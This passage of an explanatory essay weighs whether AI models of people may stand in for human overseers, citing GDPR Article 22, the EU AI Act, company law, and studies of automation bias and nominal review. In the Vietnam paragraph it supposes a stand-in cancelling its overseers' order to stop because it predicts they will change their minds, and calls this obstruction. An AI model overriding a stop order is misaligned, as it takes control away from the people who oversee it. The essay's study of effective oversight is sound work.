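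Even if Ana can't answer, the medical comparison only weakly supports predicting her vote. If she is in a coma, her family should ask what treatment she would have wanted, because it is her body and nobody else can be the patient in her place. Her seat as director, which someone else can fill, exists to protect the people who depend on the company's products, and they need a competent overseer more than Ana's particular opinion. The company should call in a deputy, or let the other four members vote if the rules allow it. Whoever votes could read a prediction of what Ana would have said, as they might read notes she had left, and then decide for themselves.

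## What the law asks of human overseers and how well they perform

Company law often requires a deputy who votes in Ana's place to be a human being, or *natural person*, as distinct from a *legal person* such as a company. Some laws reserve a task for natural persons, while others let software decide but give the people affected a right to involve a human. Both kinds of law rely on overseers to do more than sign what a machine has decided, and the evidence on how often they do is discouraging.

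### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the EU's general rule on automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An automatic loan refusal would normally count.

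An organisation may leave the decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person must still be able to give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Suppose a bank trains a model on ten years of decisions by one of its loan officers, Farid, and lets it decide new applications. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that processing is automated if it happens without human intervention. The model's decisions would therefore be solely automated, even if they matched Farid's 99% of the time.

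Farid couldn't change this by appointing the model. On the middle view, a stand-in gets its authority from the overseer who appoints it, but under Article 22 the consent that matters is the applicant's. Even if she agreed to let the model decide, she could still ask for Farid himself or one of his colleagues after a refusal.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that people must exercise. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, point out that the answer has far-reaching consequences for both the organisations that automate decisions and the people affected. If it is a prohibition, a bank breaks the law whenever it lets a model decide on an application and no exception applies. If it is only a right, the bank may be safe until an applicant objects, and many applicants won't know that a model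 decided.

The word "solely" also leaves a loophole. If Farid clicks "approve" on each of the model's decisions without opening the file, the bank can claim that a human took part. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, the model's output could count as the decision if Farid nearly always follows it.

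The United Kingdom kept *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* when it left the EU, but Parliament rewrote Article 22 in 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so Farid's unthinking click wouldn't stop a decision from counting as solely automated. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful, with Parliament's approval. Most of the new text had not yet taken effect in late January 2026, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the old article as repealed in the UK and still in force in the EU.

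The British version defines human involvement more strictly but allows more automation. It mainly restricts decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, a bank could use the model of Farid as long as it told applicants about the decision and let them comment, contest it and involve a human.

EU law may also become more permissive. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it. The EU's data protection authorities want Article 22 to remain a prohibition in principle. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package. The package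 isn't law yet, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament has yet to adopt a position.

None of this would do much to protect the release board's role, because Article 22 covers decisions about individuals and the board decides about products. A patient whose hospital installs a faulty patch may suffer far more than someone refused a loan, but nobody has made a decision about her in particular.

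### Natural persons in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing, and many medical devices. The amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends.

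The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that used such a system to adjust patients' treatment couldn't assign a digital twin of its head nurse to oversee it, however accurate the twin was.

But the nurse wouldn't have to approve every adjustment. Under Article 14, oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the system could act on its own while she watched and stepped in when necessary. A model of the nurse could even be part of the system and make many of its decisions, as long as a living person could overrule it. For most high-risk systems, the Act reserves the power to intervene for people but doesn't require them to make each decision.

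The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and models of those people wouldn't count. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

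Verfassungsblog doubts that the duties will achieve much, because Article 14 presumes that overseers have an almost superhuman ability to monitor a complex system, detect its faults, interpret its output and know when to stop it. The blog also describes a less demanding approach in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform can remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, qualified staff must take part in reviewing the complaint. A model of a moderator could therefore make the first decision but couldn't replace the staff who review complaints.

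### Directors, managers and human control

Company law bears most directly on the release board. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person. Shareholders can vote by proxy, but directors can't, because shareholders elected them for their own judgement. A digital twin voting for Ana would break both rules, since it isn't a natural person and even a human friend couldn't vote in her place.

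British law requires at least one director to be a natural person. The others can be companies, but a computer program is neither a natural person nor a company. Many British companies allow *alternate directors*. Under the standard rules for public companies, Ana could name another director, or someone the board approves, to attend and vote in her place. This resembles the middle view, but the law doesn't treat an alternate as Ana's agent. He has a director's duties and is liable for what he does, so the board gets another accountable overseer, whether or not he votes as Ana would have.

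*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI called SKAI to its board in 2025. The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Nothing in the account suggests that SKAI imitates a particular director, so this is a case of delegating to an AI's own judgement.

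A recruiter of directors told Birchall he knew of other boards that had given a bot a vote, but said this was still "very uncommon". Some executives rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues, a purely advisory use. In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, but its chief executive called giving an AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

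California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions rules out replacing the responsible manager with a model of her, because the model's decision is still made by AI. The manager could consult the model, but this raises the same problem as the word "solely" in Article 22. If she fires everyone the model selects without looking into any of the cases, she has added very little to the AI's decision.

Vietnam's 2026 rule against obstructing human control of AI protects people's ability to intervene. A company could probably let a stand-in make decisions without breaking this rule, as long as the responsible people could still stop the system. The stand-in would clearly be obstructing them if it cancelled their order to stop because it predicted that they would change their minds.

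### A virtual minister and a dead witness

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI assistant called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. He promised it would make government tenders free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal responsibility stayed with a living politician who can lose an election.

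Diella's title reveals little about who makes the decisions. If officials study each bid and use Diella's ranking as advice, it is only an adviser, but if they sign whatever it recommends, it chooses the winners. Diella doesn't imitate any particular minister, so how accurately it could predict one's decisions is irrelevant. The argument for using it is that software can't take bribes, but this doesn't prevent bribery of the people who write, maintain and instruct the software.

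In May 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021. Pelkey's sister wrote the words, and AI simulated his face and voice. The simulated Pelkey said that he believed in forgiveness and that in another life he and his killer could probably have been friends. The judge praised the video and sentenced the killer to ten and a half years in prison, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

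The video informed the judge's decision but didn't replace anyone with the authority to make it. If Pelkey had survived, he could have addressed the court but couldn't have set the sentence. The video was also only weak evidence of his wishes, since the words were his sister's guess about what he would have said. She had asked for the maximum sentence herself, which suggests she was at least trying to express his view and not her own.

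When a woman reads out her guess about her brother's wishes, a judge can easily remember that it is a guess. That is harder when a video delivers the words with his face and voice, so the video may influence the judge too much. The defence gave notice of appeal, and its lawyer expected the appeal court to consider whether the judge had relied improperly on the video. A board that wants to know what an absent member would have said faces the same risk. It should probably read a written prediction, with the evidence for it, rather than watch a lifelike double of her.

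### What happens when people check a machine

Most of these rules assume that a person who reviews a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gathers evidence that people often don't. The review comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data.

The review describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience became much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, though the drop was smaller for the most experienced. In the published results, the least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right about 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

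Explanations don't reliably solve the problem, because they can help a reviewer find a mistake but can also make it more convincing. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with a machine learning system's recommendation. Wrong recommendations significantly reduced the clinicians' accuracy when paired with a limited but easy-to-understand explanation. However, the EDPS also cites research in which simple explanations made people rely less on an AI, at least when the task was hard and they stood to gain from getting it right.

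The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or lending to study whether they would correct for bias in AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce discrimination, some from a system without this feature, and others saw none. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They therefore had their own reasons for their decisions, which came partly from their employers, and were not just deferring to the AI.

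Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether people are exercising judgement. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An external audit found that officers followed the system's assessment in 95% of cases. This looks like automation bias, but officers using their own judgement would also agree with a very good system most of the time.

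Suppose a system like this assesses 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong, and that officers change 50 of its assessments. If each change turns a wrong assessment into a right one or the reverse, their review could have any of these results:

| Assessments the officers change | Wrong assessments after review |
|---|---|
| All 50 wrong ones | 0 |
| 25 wrong ones and 25 right ones | 50 |
| 50 right ones | 100 |

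The officers agree with the system 95% of the time in every row. They catch all its mistakes in the first row, leave the number of errors unchanged in the second, and double it in the third. To learn which row is closest to the truth, an auditor needs to check the cases the officers changed and a sample of those they left alone.

These studies compare people's decisions with a right answer or with a machine's recommendation. None compares a rushed overseer's decisions with those of a model of that overseer, which a company would need to do before replacing one with the other. But they do show that having a human in the process doesn't guarantee that anyone has used their judgement.

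### A signature without judgement

This evidence supports what may be the best practical argument for stand-ins. Suppose the five directors had to approve all 200,000 patches a day themselves. Even if they divided the patches among themselves and did nothing else for eight hours, they would have 0.72 seconds per patch. They would approve almost every patch in their own names without forming an opinion about it.

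If a digital twin of Ana predicted what she would say after studying the file for a full day, as Christiano suggests, its answer could be closer to her considered judgement than her own click. Some AI agents already have a second model approve actions that users once approved.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. According to the EDPS, advisers could overrule the program, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overruling it because they feared scrutiny from above.

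Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did more damage. From 2016 to 2019 it compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to check the notices, and they had the power and knowledge to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without a proper review because managers gave them targets for volume.

A nominal overseer can be worse than none. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a patch shuts down a hospital, investigators will find Ana's name on the approval, and the company can blame her for missing something nobody could have noticed in 0.72 seconds.

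Farid's signature could also harm the people a decision affects. If a bank admits that software alone decides on loans, applicants have the protections in Article 22. If she signs every decision without reading it, the bank can claim that those protections don't apply. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume decisions are automated when their staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. That is sensible even if a court might disagree, because without that presumption the applicant would have neither a human's judgement nor the right to demand it.

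When nobody can review the decisions properly, dropping the signature is more honest than keeping it. But the twin may sign instead only if someone with the authority to appoint it has done so. The argument also doesn't apply to major releases, because five directors with ten releases a year have plenty of time to read the files.

### Giving overseers a job they can do

One reply to the argument for stand-ins is to give overseers fewer, better-chosen decisions. If 20 of the day's patches could shut down a hospital, one director could review each of them for an hour. This would take 20 hours in total, or half of the directors' combined working day. Reviewing all 200,000 patches for five minutes each would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers, who would probably do a worse job on the 20 dangerous ones.

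Under this reply, humans would actually decide the gravest cases and set the limits within which software handles the other 199,980 patches a day. People who favour stand-ins could accept this too, and then argue about whether a model of the directors or a written policy should handle those patches. A written policy has the advantage that the directors can read it and know what they have approved.

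The EDPS review adopts four conditions for effective oversight from 2024 research by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to overrule it and suitable intentions, so more time alone wouldn't be enough. The Polish advisers were formally allowed to intervene but often had too little time, training or freedom to do so. In 2020, Britain's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

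Competence is harder to provide when the machine is better than the person at the task. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". She also noted that overseers can still judge whether a result is acceptable, even if they can't verify each step. For example, a director who can't evaluate a patch's code can ask which hospitals will run it, what happens if it fails and how quickly engineers can remove it.

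The order in which overseers see information also matters. In some AI-assisted radiology, doctors record their own assessment before they see the machine's. The EDPS suggests that auditors consider this arrangement elsewhere because it can reduce automation bias. It would also make agreement much more informative. If VioGén's officers recorded their own estimates first and still agreed with the system 95% of the time, that would be good evidence that they had reached the same conclusions independently.

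A second reviewer can help for the same reason. If two directors each miss half of the dangerous patches and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter will get past both. But if both have read the same confident AI recommendation, they may make the same mistakes, and the second director will add little. The AI Act therefore sensibly requires two people to verify each biometric match separately.

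Overseers also have to be able to refuse without being punished. The Joint Research Centre's findings suggest that even a well-trained reviewer may put her employer's goals ahead of fairness. A company that wants honest refusals shouldn't tie a director's pay to the number of releases she approves, or let the managers whose product she rejects decide whether she keeps her seat. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust of overseers into the rules. Several people would make each decision, they would serve for limited terms, and those affected could challenge them in court. The EDPS adds that even this might fail in an organisation whose norms are biased.

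Overseers of a reliable system also struggle to stay attentive, because they rarely see anything go wrong. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber's system did too little to prevent such distraction. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage and immediately telling screeners whether they noticed them.

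A company could test its directors the same way, by adding ten patches with known faults to the ones they review and making sure nobody can install the faulty ones. If Ana approved all ten, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that she catches at most about 26% of such faults. It would then have to decide whether to replace her or give her more time, better information or more training. A digital twin should take the same test, since a perfect copy of Ana would also approve all ten.
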